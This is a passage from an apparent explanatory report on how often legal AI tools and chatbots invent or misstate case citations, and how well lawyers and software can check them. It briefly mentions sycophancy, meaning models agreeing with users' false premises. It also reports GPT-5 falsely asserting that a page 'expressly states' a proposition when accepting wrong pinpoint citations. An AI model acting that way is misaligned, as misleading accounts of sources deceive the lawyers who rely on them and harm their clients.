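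The average accuracy scores don't show how many responses contained errors. Graders gave each response from zero to three points for accuracy, and one that reached the right conclusion with minor errors or omissions could get two. A tool could average 80% if 20% of its responses were completely wrong and the rest were perfect, or if 60% had minor faults and the rest were perfect. So the scores don't support LLRX's conclusion that about one in five responses contained errors.

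The test was also easier than real research in one respect, because each question specified which law to search, such as "California primary law". Scores averaged 14 points lower on the 14 questions that involved more than one jurisdiction.

Vals AI discloses that at least one participant is its customer. It also lets vendors withdraw before publication, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then didn't want its results made public. The published scores therefore come only from vendors that agreed to release them, and are probably higher than scores for the whole market would be. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that the market leaders, including Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis, are missing.

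Other tests that included major products are much smaller or measure something else. LawSites' *In AI Smackdown, Law Librarians Compare Legal AI Research Platforms* (2025) describes a comparison of Lexis+ AI, Westlaw Precision AI and Vincent AI on three research scenarios. The librarians found all three competent on basic questions but sometimes inconsistent, and recommended treating them as starting points. LLRX summarizes a randomized trial with 127 law students. Students who used Vincent AI handed in work with about as many hallucinations as those who used no AI, while those who used an OpenAI model without retrieval introduced more. The result is encouraging for retrieval, but students could correct the tool's mistakes before handing in their work, so the trial doesn't measure how often the tool's raw answers are wrong.

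In 2026, some evaluators have turned to surveys of the law in all 50 states. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) examines AI surveys of statutes, which Westlaw and Lexis+ AI both promote as saving days or weeks of work. UNC Law Library's *Coming Soon* (2026) compares the two companies' survey tools on one topic, intentional infliction of emotional distress. But for ordinary research questions, there still seems to be no independent error rate for the current versions of CoCounsel or Protégé.

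### Fabricated citations from general-purpose models

The evidence is better for general chatbots, because anyone can test them. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave the same 92 prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1. Each had been the default in the free version of ChatGPT. The prompts asked for documents like those in which courts had found invented citations. (The same paper introduces LePhantomCite, a benchmark for software that checks citations.)

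The researchers looked up more than 8,000 case citations in Westlaw and in CourtListener, a free archive of court opinions. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or if the name and reference belonged to different cases. The rate fell from around 25% for the early GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o model in mid-2024. It then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025, an increase unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001).

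The reason for the rise is unclear. Newer models cite more cases per document than older ones, and the cases are less well known, which might make them harder to recall. But the GPT-4o models cited the least-known cases, and one of them had the lowest error rate. The series stops at GPT-5.1, so it doesn't cover the models released in 2026. Still, it shows that a lawyer can't assume a newer model will invent fewer cases.

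These rates are per citation, while the Stanford rates are per response. If each citation has a 1.23% chance of being invented, a brief with ten citations has a 12% chance of containing at least one invented citation. At 6.57%, the chance is 49%. These calculations assume that the errors are independent. If errors cluster in certain briefs, fewer briefs are affected. Liu and colleagues describe their figures as a lower bound because they didn't count real cases cited for claims that the cases don't support.

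The error rate depends heavily on how an error is defined. According to LLRX, GPT-4 hallucinated on 58% of the questions in *Large Legal Fictions*, a 2024 study, compared with 43% in the Stanford test. Its successor, GPT-4o, invented 1.23% of its citations. Most of the gap between these figures comes from differences in what the researchers asked and what they counted.

### Adding legal search to a model

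Retrieval should help most with fabricated citations, since the model has real ones in front of it. Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *LegalCiteTrust*, tested whether it also makes the citations more reliable in other ways. They asked seven AI systems to write long research reports on 72 topics in Chinese law and scored each cited law or case on three questions:

- **Existence:** Can a reader find the source from the name, article number or docket number given?
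- **Fidelity:** Does the report describe the source accurately, including its conditions and exceptions?
- **Applicability:** Does the source support the particular claim made in the report, and not just concern the same topic?

They multiplied the three scores for each citation and averaged the results to get a Trust score between 0 and 1. A citation that scores 0 on any of the three therefore gets 0 overall, and one that scores 0.9 on all three gets only 0.73.

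The seven systems had average Trust scores between 0.72 and 0.91. Farui, a Chinese legal AI product, had the highest, but its reports covered only about 40% of the required material and provided almost no legal authority for it. Qwen_DR, a system that researches in several steps, provided the most authority and had the lowest Trust score. A system can get a higher Trust score by citing little, and a report with no citations gets a perfect 1.0. Li and colleagues therefore score coverage and the amount of supporting authority separately.

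A second experiment used one general-purpose model, Qwen36 plus, and changed only what it could search. Its Trust score was 0.77 with no search and 0.80 with a tool for searching legislation. When a tool for searching cases was added, the reports contained far more supporting authority (a score of 0.49, up from 0.32 with no search), but Trust fell to 0.74. Compared with no search, the model was slightly more reliable at citing sources that exist (existence), but less reliable at describing them (fidelity) and applying them (applicability).

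Part of this drop probably reflects a harder task. The model cited only four cases in all 72 reports without search and 146 with case search, so it had far more opportunities to misuse them. Still, a lawyer who moves from a chatbot to a retrieval-grounded tool should expect a similar change in the kind of error. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) describes the same pattern more generally. Legal AI without retrieval made up citations entirely, while tools with retrieval tend to cite real documents that are out of date or incomplete.

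### How retrieval goes wrong

The commercial tools in the Stanford test listed the documents they had retrieved, so Magesh and colleagues could compare each list with the answer and work out the likely causes of an error.

Sometimes the search misses the authority that matters. One bar exam question was whether a court should dismiss a lawsuit over a death in a plane crash. The real issue was negligence, but Ask Practical Law AI matched the words of the question without first identifying the legal problem, and it retrieved material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases. In the more recent Vals AI test, one question was how many states require hospitals to use a uniform application for financial assistance. None of the legal tools found Colorado's law, whose repeal was just taking effect.

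A tool can also apply the law of the wrong place. The Stanford researchers asked whether the law can stop a person under a domestic-violence restraining order from buying a gun in the Fifth Circuit, which includes Texas. Ask Practical Law AI answered yes and cited an article on gun regulation. The article did describe a federal ban on possessing guns, but then explained that the Fifth Circuit had held it unconstitutional. So the tool gave the national rule to someone who had asked about the exception. (The Supreme Court reversed the Fifth Circuit in June 2024, after the test, so a grader might mark the same answer differently today.)

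Legal AI tools can also present outdated law as current. In an answer about searching a driver's car for identification, Lexis+ AI presented a rule from the California case *Arturo D.* as good law and cited *People v. Lopez*, the decision that overturned *Arturo D.* Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without a citation. Magesh and colleagues suspect that it added citations after writing the text and left out any case with a red KeyCite flag. If so, a feature meant to keep bad law out of the answer removed the link from the sentences that most needed checking.

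The position paper *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that researchers should count such problems as errors, along with authority that doesn't fit the stage of the case.

Finally, the model can misread a source even when the search succeeds. Westlaw's tool answered that the Supreme Court had held in *Robers v. U.S.* that a lender who receives the collateral for a fraudulent loan has recovered part of the loan money. The Court held the opposite. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against camping on state land and cited the decision in which the Missouri Supreme Court had struck that law down. Judicial opinions are easy to misread in this way because judges describe the losing argument, the lower court's ruling or the challenged statute before explaining why they reject it.

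The mix of causes varied by product. Reasoning errors, which include this kind of misreading, contributed to 61% of Westlaw's hallucinated responses and 28% of Lexis+ AI's. Poor retrieval contributed to 20% of Westlaw's and 47% of Lexis+ AI's. A response could have several causes. For those versions, reading the cited passage was more useful to lawyers using Westlaw, and running a separate search was more useful to those using Lexis+ AI.

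Sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users who are wrong, contributed to no more than 6% of any legal tool's hallucinated responses to the Stanford questions, although LLRX ranks it among the most dangerous patterns in legal AI. When a question contained a false premise, Lexis+ AI and Westlaw often corrected it. There were only 22 such questions, so these results are reassuring but not conclusive.

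*CanLegalRAGBench* (2026), a benchmark on Canadian case law, found that some answers attached a true statement to the wrong retrieved document, and others described an optional step in a statute as mandatory. It also found that around 60% of the errors flagged by its AI grader were not real errors, because the grader had penalized things such as conversational or connecting text. Published error rates that depend on AI graders may therefore be too high, unless people have checked the grades.

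### What better retrieval can achieve

Legal AI tools miss relevant authority partly because of how they are designed, including how their designers divide the law into chunks for searching. *Verifiable Retrieval for Legal Reasoning through Structure-driven Knowledge Graph* (Siddig, Tugeev and Georges, 2026) compared several ways of dividing 58 German federal codes. It used the facts of each of 12,037 decisions by Germany's Federal Court of Justice as a search query, then checked whether the top five results contained the provisions the judges had cited.

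German codes have numbered sections, which divide into subsections, sentences and numbered items. The researchers compared chunks that followed each of these divisions with chunks cut every 100 words. They scored each method by the share of cited provisions it found per 1,000 words of chunk length. Following the structure of the law improved the score only when the chunks were small. At the level of sections, chunks made of single numbered items scored 3.25, compared with 1.10 for the 100-word chunks and 0.85 for chunks made of whole sections.

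The score divides by length because longer chunks cover more provisions but also give the model more irrelevant text to read. This favors short chunks, and it makes it hard to see how little any of the methods found. A score of 1.10 for 100-word chunks works out to about 11% of the sections that the judges cited. For subsection chunks, which average 71 words, the figure is about 14%.

Siddig and colleagues also tried adding related text to each result, such as the provisions it refers to. The results then included slightly more of the cited law, but not enough to justify the extra text. All the methods were much better at finding the right code than the right provision within it. The researchers attribute this to the difference between the everyday language people use to describe facts and the abstract language of statutes. Ask Practical Law AI failed on the plane crash question for the same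 reason. The researchers tested only the search, so their results don't show whether smaller chunks would lead to fewer errors in a written answer.

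## What can a lawyer establish by opening the cited source?

A lawyer who opens the cited source can confirm that the case exists, that the tool's answer quotes it correctly and, after some reading, that it supports the proposition. She can't learn from the opinion whether a later court overruled it, and the tool's links won't lead her to a controlling case that the tool missed.

The table lists eight checks, roughly from easiest to hardest. The last column gives the corresponding type of error from a five-type taxonomy that Liu and colleagues based on real court filings.

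| Check | Does the link alone settle it? | What settles it | Error type |
|---|---|---|---|
| The case exists | Yes, if it opens the opinion | The link, or a search of other databases if the link fails | Non-existent citation |
| The name and reference belong together | Yes, if the lawyer compares both with the top of the opinion | The first page of the opinion | Case name mismatch |
| The quotation is there | Only if it opens the quoted words | A word search of the full opinion | Verbatim misquote |
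| The pinpoint page is right | Only if the copy shows the reporter's page numbers | The cited page, in a copy with page numbers | Incorrect pincite |
| The passage supports the proposition | No | The full opinion, plus judgment | Content misrepresentation |
| The passage is part of the holding | No | The full opinion | No separate type |
| The case is still good law | No | A citator, then the later cases it lists | None |
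| The case binds this court | No, it shows only which court decided the case | The court hierarchy, plus fresh research for higher or later authority | None |

One citation can have several of these errors. The taxonomy covers only whether a citation represents its source accurately, so a brief could be free of all five errors and still rely on a case that a later court overruled or that comes from the wrong state.

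### Is it a real case, and the right one?

In a federal lawsuit in Nevada, a plaintiff without a lawyer cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", which does not exist. A citation that leads to a different, real case is harder to spot. In *Bevins v. Colgate-Palmolive*, another example from Liu and colleagues, the plaintiff's lawyer cited "Tinch v. Video Indus. Servs.", supposedly a Pennsylvania appeals ruling of March 27, 2019, with the Westlaw number 2019 WL 1396975. That number belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob*, which a federal court in New York decided on March 28, 2019. A lawyer who looks up the number finds a real opinion from the right year, and so also has to compare the case names and courts.

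A successful search shows that a cited case exists, but a failed search doesn't prove that the case is fake, because the database may lack it. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, a study of whether language models can check citations, writes that database lookup largely solves the problem of fake citations, but this is true only if the database is nearly complete. In the test documents that Liu and colleagues used, a CourtListener lookup returned nothing for 132 correct citations. Free collections are most likely to lack little-known cases, especially those with only a Westlaw number.

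A lawyer should therefore try a second database before concluding that a case is invented. This costs money in the United States, where commercial providers routinely bill up to $100 per query, according to Liu and colleagues. Canada has a free national database, CanLII, with generally complete coverage of decisions since 2001, so an Ontario tribunal could reasonably say that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII".

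### The *Zubulake* quotation

Verma gives an example from a real court filing that cited a genuine case with a genuine reference. The case was *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg LLC*, 217 F.R.D. 309, at 322 (S.D.N.Y. 2003), a federal trial court decision well known to lawyers who handle electronic evidence. (F.R.D. stands for Federal Rules Decisions, another reporter.) The filing attributed these words to the opinion: "Counsel must take affirmative steps to monitor compliance. The duty to supervise is nondelegable."

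A lawyer who clicked on a link to this case would find a real opinion. The parties, volume, first page, court and year would all match, so the citation would pass the first two checks. If she then searched the text, she would discover that the opinion does not contain the quotation.

The lawyer needs to search the whole opinion, not just page 322. If the quoted words had appeared on another page, the pincite would have been wrong, which is easy to correct. Since they appear nowhere in the opinion, they are a misquote.

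According to the analysis that Verma reproduces, the idea behind the false quotation reflects general principles discussed in the series of *Zubulake* opinions. This makes the error more dangerous, since a lawyer who knows the field would find the sentence plausible and might not look it up. Deleting the quotation marks would not fix the citation, because she would still need to cite a page that states the duty, perhaps in another opinion from the series.

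Some misquotes are much smaller. Liu and colleagues built their benchmark by changing one or two words in real quotations. For example, they changed "falls within those carve-outs" to "resides within those exclusions". A lawyer who reads only for the sense will miss the change because the meaning survives, but searching the source for the quoted words will catch it.

A lawyer has to read the cited page to check a pinpoint citation. In one of Verma's test examples, the text quotes a securities ruling about Donald Trump's Atlantic City casinos for the point that courts must analyze statements in context. Verma changed the page number from 364 to 371. Page 371 is in the same opinion, but it describes competition among casinos and contains nothing about context.

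Lawyers often cannot check a pincite (a citation to a specific page) against a free copy of an opinion. Official page numbers come from commercial publishers' formatting, and 19.9% of the opinions that software retrieved in the tests by Liu and colleagues had no page numbers or no usable text. Yet some judges insist on pincites. In *SASC v. School Supply Connection* (2024), a federal court in Ohio warned a lawyer that it would disregard case citations without them.

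### Does the passage support the proposition?

Liu and colleagues take their example of content misrepresentation from *Jakes v. Youngblood*, a defamation case. A defense lawyer wrote that in *Blackwell v. Eskin*, a Pennsylvania appeals court had emphasized that plaintiffs must show the precise content and origin of a defamatory statement. *Blackwell* is real, but the opinion doesn't discuss how a complaint must identify the defamatory words.

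A lawyer who read *Blackwell* would notice that, but she might miss a proposition that is only slightly too broad. Liu and colleagues created one such error by changing a statement that "these rules" cannot support a claim for retaliatory discharge (firing a worker as punishment) to say that "any private policies" cannot support such a claim under Kansas law. The altered version keeps the subject and most of the words, but it extends a ruling on one set of rules to all private policies in the state.

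The facts in a cited source can also differ from those in the question. *CanLegalRAGBench* includes a question from someone whose former partner keeps coming into the house uninvited. Two of the systems it tested retrieved a passage about police officers who entered a suspect's home without permission during a murder investigation. A highlighted excerpt might look relevant because both situations involve an unwanted entry into a home, but the legal question is different, and a lawyer would have to read the facts to see that.

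A lawyer also has to consider why the writer cited the case. Verma worked with three legal analysts, all with litigation experience, to sort citations by purpose. Substantive citations support a statement of law, for example by citing *Mullane v. Central Hanover Bank* for the rule that due process requires adequate notice. Procedural citations record what happened to a case, for example that an appeals court affirmed it. Secondary citations add background, a comparison or contrary authority, often after a signal such as "see also" or "but see". Citing a case that contradicts the preceding sentence is an error unless "but see" introduces the citation. About 70% of the citations in the court opinions and briefs Verma studied were substantive.

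Experienced readers don't always agree on whether a case supports a sentence. Verma's three analysts labeled citations as on point or not, without knowing the expected answers. Some citations were originals, and others had a deliberately wrong case or page. Of the citations that all three labeled, they all agreed on nine of the ten from court opinions and eight of the ten from briefs.

These samples are tiny, and the percentages may overstate how much the analysts agreed. When nearly all the citations get the same label, people will often agree by chance. Fleiss' kappa, a common measure that corrects for this, was −0.07 for the briefs, which is no better than chance. Verma considers kappa unstable when the labels are so lopsided and prefers another measure, Gwet's AC1, which gives 0.85.

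The task was also simpler than real work, because the analysts could answer only yes or no. Verma points out that in practice, support may depend on an analogy between two sets of facts or on how broadly the lawyer reads a holding. Two careful lawyers could read all of *Kontrick* and disagree about whether it supports a claim about a different bankruptcy deadline. A lawyer who opens the opinion can verify what it says, but she still has to argue that it supports the claim.

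### Holding, later history and court

A link to a highlighted passage can open in the middle of a dissent. The lawyer has to scroll up to see whose opinion it is, then work out whether the point is part of the holding or only dicta.

The lawyer needs a citator to check the case's later history, because CourtListener doesn't show whether a case is still good law. As the *Casey* example showed, she should check the older cases that the passage relies on as well as the cited case. If the citator shows a warning, she has to read the later decision, because it may have rejected a different part of the opinion from the one cited.

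To find out whether a case binds the judge, the lawyer first checks which court the citation names and where that court sits in the hierarchy. In *AI and the Courts*, Lebovits (2026), a New York trial judge, lists "jurisdictional slippage" among the signs of unchecked AI work. This includes treating a federal standard of review, or another state's, as New York law. A brief with this error could quote sound federal cases accurately, pass the first seven checks and still apply the wrong standard.

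Lebovits advises lawyers to confirm all cited material, including "givens" such as legal standards. These are easy to skip because nobody disputes them. The invented cases in *Dec v. Mullin* were in a passage of this kind.

### Omissions

Jurisdictional slippage also includes ignoring controlling decisions of the Appellate Division, the New York appeals court directly above the trial courts. This is harder to detect because a lawyer can see from a citation that a case is federal, but she can't tell from the page that an Appellate Division case is missing.

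An invented case or a misstated holding appears in the output, so a lawyer can check it against the cited source. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, an analysis of New York's rules on AI, calls these errors of commission and calls a missing authority or fact an error of omission. According to Williams, a lawyer can find an omission only by redoing the work the tool was supposed to do. Reviewing the output therefore can't fulfill the duty of review, even in principle.

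Williams is right that checking the output isn't enough, but a lawyer doesn't always have to repeat all the research. She can look for missing cases where they are most likely to be, without using the AI tool:

- **Follow the best case forward.** A citator lists the later decisions that cite a case. The lawyer can limit the list to the courts that bind her judge, which for a New York trial court are mainly the Appellate Division and the state's highest court, the Court of Appeals.
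- **Search the controlling court directly.** A keyword search of that court's opinions can find a case that doesn't cite any of the authorities in the answer.
- **Read a treatise or an annotated statute.** Their authors and editors arrange cases by legal issue, so these sources can also reveal that the tool misunderstood the question.
- **Research the other side's argument.** A tool that received a one-sided question may have left out the cases that opposing counsel will cite.

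Asking the same tool again is a weaker check because it will probably search the same collection in a similar way. The New York City Bar Association advises lawyers to supplement AI research with human research, according to Williams.

Neither these searches nor traditional research can prove that nothing is missing. Retrieval leaves a lot out. In *CanLegalRAGBench*, the first ten results from one of the best systems contained on average 46% of the cases in the reference set for a question, and the first 25 contained 63%. These were research systems, not commercial products. The missing cases were not necessarily important, because a lawyer can often write a sound answer from a few of the many cases that may be relevant. An omission matters most when the missing case is controlling or would change the answer.

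Omissions are easier to measure in document review than in generated text. When software sorts a fixed set of documents, lawyers can read a sample of those it rejected and estimate how many relevant ones it missed. Williams notes that a generated document is a single piece of writing, not a sample, so this method doesn't work for it.

### Does checking use up the time saved?

All this reading and searching takes time, and saving time is the main reason to use the tool. Yuvaraj (2025), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, argues that the more efficient AI makes legal work, the greater the need to verify its output by hand. The tool's value is the time it saves minus the effort of checking, and Yuvaraj expects that value to be negligible in many cases. eDiscovery Today's *The Verification-Value Paradox* (2026) says checking takes time, skill and ethical attention.

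Yuvaraj, a law lecturer at the University of Auckland, says AI needs so much checking because a model doesn't understand whether a statement is true, and users can't see how it reached its answer. Lawyers have to stand by the accuracy of everything they produce. He adds that the more people trust AI, the more its mistakes harm clients.

Above the Law, a legal news site, quotes the paper's conclusion that the net value of AI to legal practice is "grossly overestimated". But Yuvaraj calls the paradox a hypothesis in *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), an article for general readers. "Hypothesis" is the better description because the argument gives reasons to expect that checking takes a lot of work but doesn't measure how much.

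Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a reply in a Canadian online legal magazine, makes this objection and several others. It argues that lawyers already verify junior colleagues' memos and expert reports, so checking is not new work, and that editing a decent draft is faster than writing one from nothing, even with verification. It also objects that Yuvaraj offers no data showing that cases found by AI take longer to verify than cases found in other ways. The reply doesn't measure these times either, and its example of a draft that is 60% good is an illustration.

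A lawyer who commented on the reply thought the extra work was obvious, because someone looking for an invented case will never find it and may need a long time to be sure it doesn't exist. Textbooks and citators don't create that problem. The commenter said the extra work also includes finding what the AI left out.

This dispute is partly about what lawyers would do without AI. Suppose a brief cites 20 cases and each takes 15 minutes to read. The lawyer has to spend those five hours whether she or a tool found the cases, so the tool doesn't add them to her work. The extra time goes to replacing bad citations and searching for omissions. However, *Slaw* also claims that many litigators don't read the cases they rely on. For them, the five hours would be extra work, even though they already had a duty to read the cases.

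*CanLegalRAGBench* reports that law students and a paralegal needed two to three hours to answer a batch of eight questions, or about 15 to 23 minutes per question. Experts later took more than an hour per question on average to judge whether the documents retrieved by several AI systems were relevant. The researchers had expected this checking to be faster than the original research. They warn of "verification debt", in which difficult manual checks use up the time saved in producing an answer.

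They also say that this wasn't a controlled experiment, and the comparison favors writing in two ways. The eight questions in a batch were variations on one situation, so the writers could reuse their research. The checkers assessed results from three retrieval methods, spending a little over 20 minutes on each if they divided their time evenly. The figures suggest that lawyers shouldn't assume checking is quick, but they don't show that checking one AI answer takes longer than writing an answer.

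A controlled study would be better evidence, but two papers give conflicting accounts of what the best-known one found. *CanLegalRAGBench* cites a 2024 experiment, *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, as showing that AI tools may improve the quality of answers but don't increase productivity. Verma cites the same experiment as suggesting that AI tools can improve productivity when lawyers use them judiciously and under supervision. At least one of these citations seems to misdescribe the experiment.

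Checking citations could take more time overall even if each check became faster. Liu and colleagues cite an argument that cheaper drafting will lead to more filings, and therefore more citations for opponents and judges to verify. The longest brief they collected predates ChatGPT and has more than 1,000 citations. In several cases, lawyers who filed unchecked AI citations said they did so because they lacked time.

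The balance probably depends on the task. If a tool extracts a clause from a contract and highlights it, the lawyer can compare the extract with the contract in seconds, but she still has to look elsewhere for any clause it missed. If it writes a memo on an unsettled question, she needs to do all eight checks and search for omissions. Williams observes that reviewing some AI output takes as much work as redoing it.

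Williams writes that when checking takes that much effort, a lawyer can decline the task, do it without the tool, verify everything anyway, or verify what she can and accept the remaining risk, which may expose her to liability. The lawyer can also use AI only for the parts of the task she can check. Lebovits recommends using it for discrete jobs such as writing database search queries and identifying leading cases. The lawyer can then run the searches and read the cases herself.

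## Can software check the citations instead?

Software can do part of the checking. It is good at finding citations to cases that don't exist, and language models usually detect when a citation leads to an unrelated case. They often miss when the cited page of the right case doesn't support the sentence, and they flag some good citations as bad. A lawyer can use a citation checker to decide what to read first, but still has to read the citations that pass.

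### Looking up a citation and judging it

The simplest citation checker is a database lookup, which doesn't require a language model. The software picks out the volume, reporter and page number, searches a collection of opinions for that reference, and compares the case name it finds with the name in the brief. The lookup catches most fabricated citations, because the reference leads either to nothing or to a case with another name. Free Law Project, the nonprofit that runs CourtListener, builds free tools for checking AI's legal work against court records (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

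A lookup would pass the *Zubulake* citation, in which only the quotation was false. To catch that error, the software has to check the quotation against the text of the opinion, which an ordinary text search can do. Deciding whether a passage supports a proposition takes judgment, so developers use a language model, which is given the sentence and the cited text and outputs yes or no.

A checker can miss bad citations or flag good ones, so it needs at least two scores. Recall is the share of bad citations that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of good citations that it wrongly flags. Recall isn't enough by itself because a checker that flagged every citation would have perfect recall without helping a lawyer find the bad ones.

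### Errors planted in real briefs

To build LePhantomCite, Liu and colleagues took 1,000 excerpts from briefs filed in federal appeals courts between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and planted errors in half of them. They added 300 statements that language models had written about what a case held, of which 42 were accurate. The resulting 1,300 passages contain 4,499 citations, of which 1,107 have an error.

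The researchers tested five models on 390 of the excerpts in two ways. In the non-agentic version, the model had only the excerpt and what it had learned in training. In the agentic version, it could take up to 30 steps, choosing each one as it went. A step could be looking up a citation in CourtListener, searching the web or reading part of an opinion, for example. They also tested Claude Code, a commercial agent from Anthropic, with the company's Opus 4.8 model and similar tools.

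Searching raised the recall of OpenAI's GPT-5 from 58.2% to 84.4%. But its precision, the share of flagged passages that contained an error, was only 40.8%, which means it raised 14 or 15 false alarms for every ten errors it correctly flagged.

F1 combines precision and recall into one number by dividing twice their product by their sum. It stays close to the lower of the two, so GPT-5's F1 was 55.0% despite its high recall. Claude Code had the highest F1, at 68.8%.

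| | GPT-5 (agentic) | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | Gemini 2.5 Flash (agentic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Recall by type of error** | | | |
| Nonexistent citation | 100.0% | 93.5% | 100.0% |
| Case name mismatch | 100.0% | 83.8% | 100.0% |
| Wrong pinpoint | 52.8% | 3.6% | 18.9% |
| Misquote | 95.2% | 71.7% | 78.6% |
| Misrepresented content | 83.2% | 66.4% | 60.3% |
| **All errors** | | | |
| Recall | 84.4% | 62.8% | 66.9% |
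| Precision | 40.8% | 76.1% | 16.9% |
| F1 | 55.0% | 68.8% | 27.0% |

The checker with the best F1 may not be the best one for a lawyer. F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, but a missed error can lead to sanctions, while a false alarm takes a few minutes to check. A lawyer about to sign a brief might prefer GPT-5, which missed about 16% of the errors, to Claude Code, which missed about 37%.

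Two features of the test probably make the checkers look better than they would in practice. First, about a quarter of the citations have errors. In a brief with fewer errors, the same checker would have lower precision, because there would be more good citations to flag by mistake. Second, the nonexistent citations are to reporters that don't exist, such as "446 Cal. Rptr. 4th 183", so a list of real reporters would be enough to catch them. The benchmark doesn't include invented decisions with plausible Westlaw numbers, which would be harder to catch.

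The agents also wasted steps. GPT-5 used up its 30 steps on 29.5% of the excerpts, although the median excerpt had only two citations, and in about half of them it repeated the same or a very similar search. Reaching the step limit accounted for more than a third of the missed errors that the researchers analyzed. GPT-5 also sometimes stopped before checking every citation. These problems would probably get worse in a full brief.

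Still, the checks found more than ten typos that the lawyers who filed the briefs had missed, including "Plyer v. Doe" for *Plyler v. Doe*.

### Missing cases and missing page numbers

Some of these failures come from the data rather than the model. Liu and colleagues extracted 27,949 distinct citations from the briefs they collected, and CourtListener lacked 2,854 of them, about 10%.

A citation can be correct even when a checker's lookup fails. When correct citations were missing from CourtListener, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 65.9% of them, GPT-5 25.0% and Claude Code about 11%. The better checkers searched other sources. When GPT-5 couldn't find *Walters v. Benedict College*, 2006 WL 644442, it searched the web, found a federal court document that cited the same case with the same number, and accepted the citation.

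That answer was right, but the method could become riskier. Invented citations now appear online in court filings and in the rulings that criticize them, so a web search may find a fake case in a genuine court document. Claude Code often searched for the opinion itself instead, which can confirm that the case exists but does not check its Westlaw or Lexis number.

Missing page numbers limit the check of pinpoints in a similar way, because a model can't tell whether a sentence is on page 511 or page 514 if its copy has no pages. This is probably the main reason why five of the six systems in the test had their lowest recall on wrong pinpoints. (The researchers conclude that misrepresented content is the hardest error to detect, but their own figures show that pinpoints were harder for these five.)

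LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters have the missing page numbers, so their own checkers could in principle do better. Someone who can't afford their databases has to rely on tools with less data. Liu and colleagues point out that this most affects people without lawyers, who are the most likely to draft with AI and the least likely to have access to commercial databases. The researchers recommend free public access to all case law.

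### Right case, wrong page

Verma avoided the database problem by giving each model the cited text. The study covers 14 configurations of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and uses real citations from court opinions and legal briefs. The model was given only the cited page or pages if the citation had a pinpoint, and the whole case if it didn't.

Verma then altered some of the citations. When Verma replaced the case with an unrelated one, the models caught 93% to 100% of the alterations. When the replacement was another case cited in the same opinion, and so probably on a related subject, they caught 74% to 93%. When Verma changed only the page number, they caught 37% to 61% in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. Their false positive rates ranged from 4% to 44% on opinions and from 5% to 52% on briefs.

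So the models still missed many wrong pinpoints even when they were given the page. Verma attributes this to the models accepting a page because it concerns the right subject, without checking that it supports the specific statement. Another page of the same case usually concerns the same dispute and often the same area of law.

GPT-5's written reasons support this. For about two-thirds of the wrong pages it accepted, they included a false claim that the page "expressly states" or "explicitly says" something. For the securities ruling on Donald Trump's casinos, GPT-5 accepted the page on competition in Atlantic City and wrongly attributed to that page a sentence about reading statements in context. A lawyer who read only that explanation would have no reason to doubt the citation.

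Many of the altered citations included a quotation. In 92% of those that GPT-5 missed, the quoted words were not on the page, so a text search would have caught most of these errors with very little computation. It would also flag some accurate quotations, since lawyers use brackets and ellipses, but it is more reliable than a language model for checking whether quoted words appear on a page.

Verma next used a stricter prompt, instructing the models to look for quoted words on the page and not to accept a case just because it was on the right topic. Recall on wrong pinpoints rose for every model, by 10 to 28 percentage points on opinions and 7 to 36 on briefs. False positive rates also rose, by 1 to 25 points. With the stricter prompt, GPT-4o-mini caught 83% of the wrong pinpoints in opinions but also flagged 64% of the good citations.

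Verma concludes that the prompt made the models more skeptical in general, rather than better at telling good citations from bad. That fits most of the models, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did somewhat better. On opinions, its recall rose from 36.5% to 51.5% while its false positive rate rose only from 4.1% to 5.1%. Two checkers built on the same model could therefore perform quite differently if their prompts differ, and a lawyer can't see or change the prompt inside most commercial products.

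Newer or larger models didn't always catch more errors. Opus 4.6 caught the lowest share of wrong pinpoints in opinions, behind two smaller Anthropic models, but it also had the lowest false positive rate. Letting GPT-5.4 reason at length before answering raised the share of errors it caught from 48.5% to 59.8% and slightly reduced its false positives.

Verma also tried swaps in which the replacement was a case that the cited opinion distinguishes or criticizes. With the normal prompt, the models caught between 68% and 100% of these, which doesn't support Verma's suggestion that they may be even harder to detect than wrong pages. But each set had fewer than 40 examples, and some models also flagged most of the good citations.

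### A brief with 40 citations

Suppose a brief has 40 citations with pinpoints, and two of the pinpoints (5%) are wrong. The table applies the rates Verma measured on court opinions to this brief.

| Checker | Recall | False positive rate | Errors caught, of 2 | False alarms, of 38 | Share of passed citations still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5% | 4.1% | 0.7 | 1.6 | 3.4% |
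| Claude Opus 4.6, stricter prompt | 51.5% | 5.1% | 1.0 | 1.9 | 2.6% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 59.8% | 13.1% | 1.2 | 5.0 | 2.4% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning, stricter prompt | 73.2% | 19.5% | 1.5 | 7.4 | 1.7% |

These figures are averages over many such briefs. In the first row, Opus 4.6 catches 36.5% of the two bad citations, or 0.73, and misses 1.27. It also flags 4.1% of the 38 good citations, or 1.56, and passes the other 36.44. In total, 37.71 citations pass, and 3.4% of them are bad.

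When Opus 4.6 passes a citation, the chance that the pinpoint is wrong therefore falls only from 5% to 3.4%. In a brief with two errors, it has a 40% chance of catching neither and a 13% chance of catching both. GPT-5.4 with reasoning catches both 36% of the time, but about four in five of its flags are false alarms.

The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- The wrong pinpoints are about as hard to spot as the ones Verma created.
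- The checker has the text of every cited page, which isn't true of free databases.
- The chance of missing one error doesn't depend on whether the checker missed the other.
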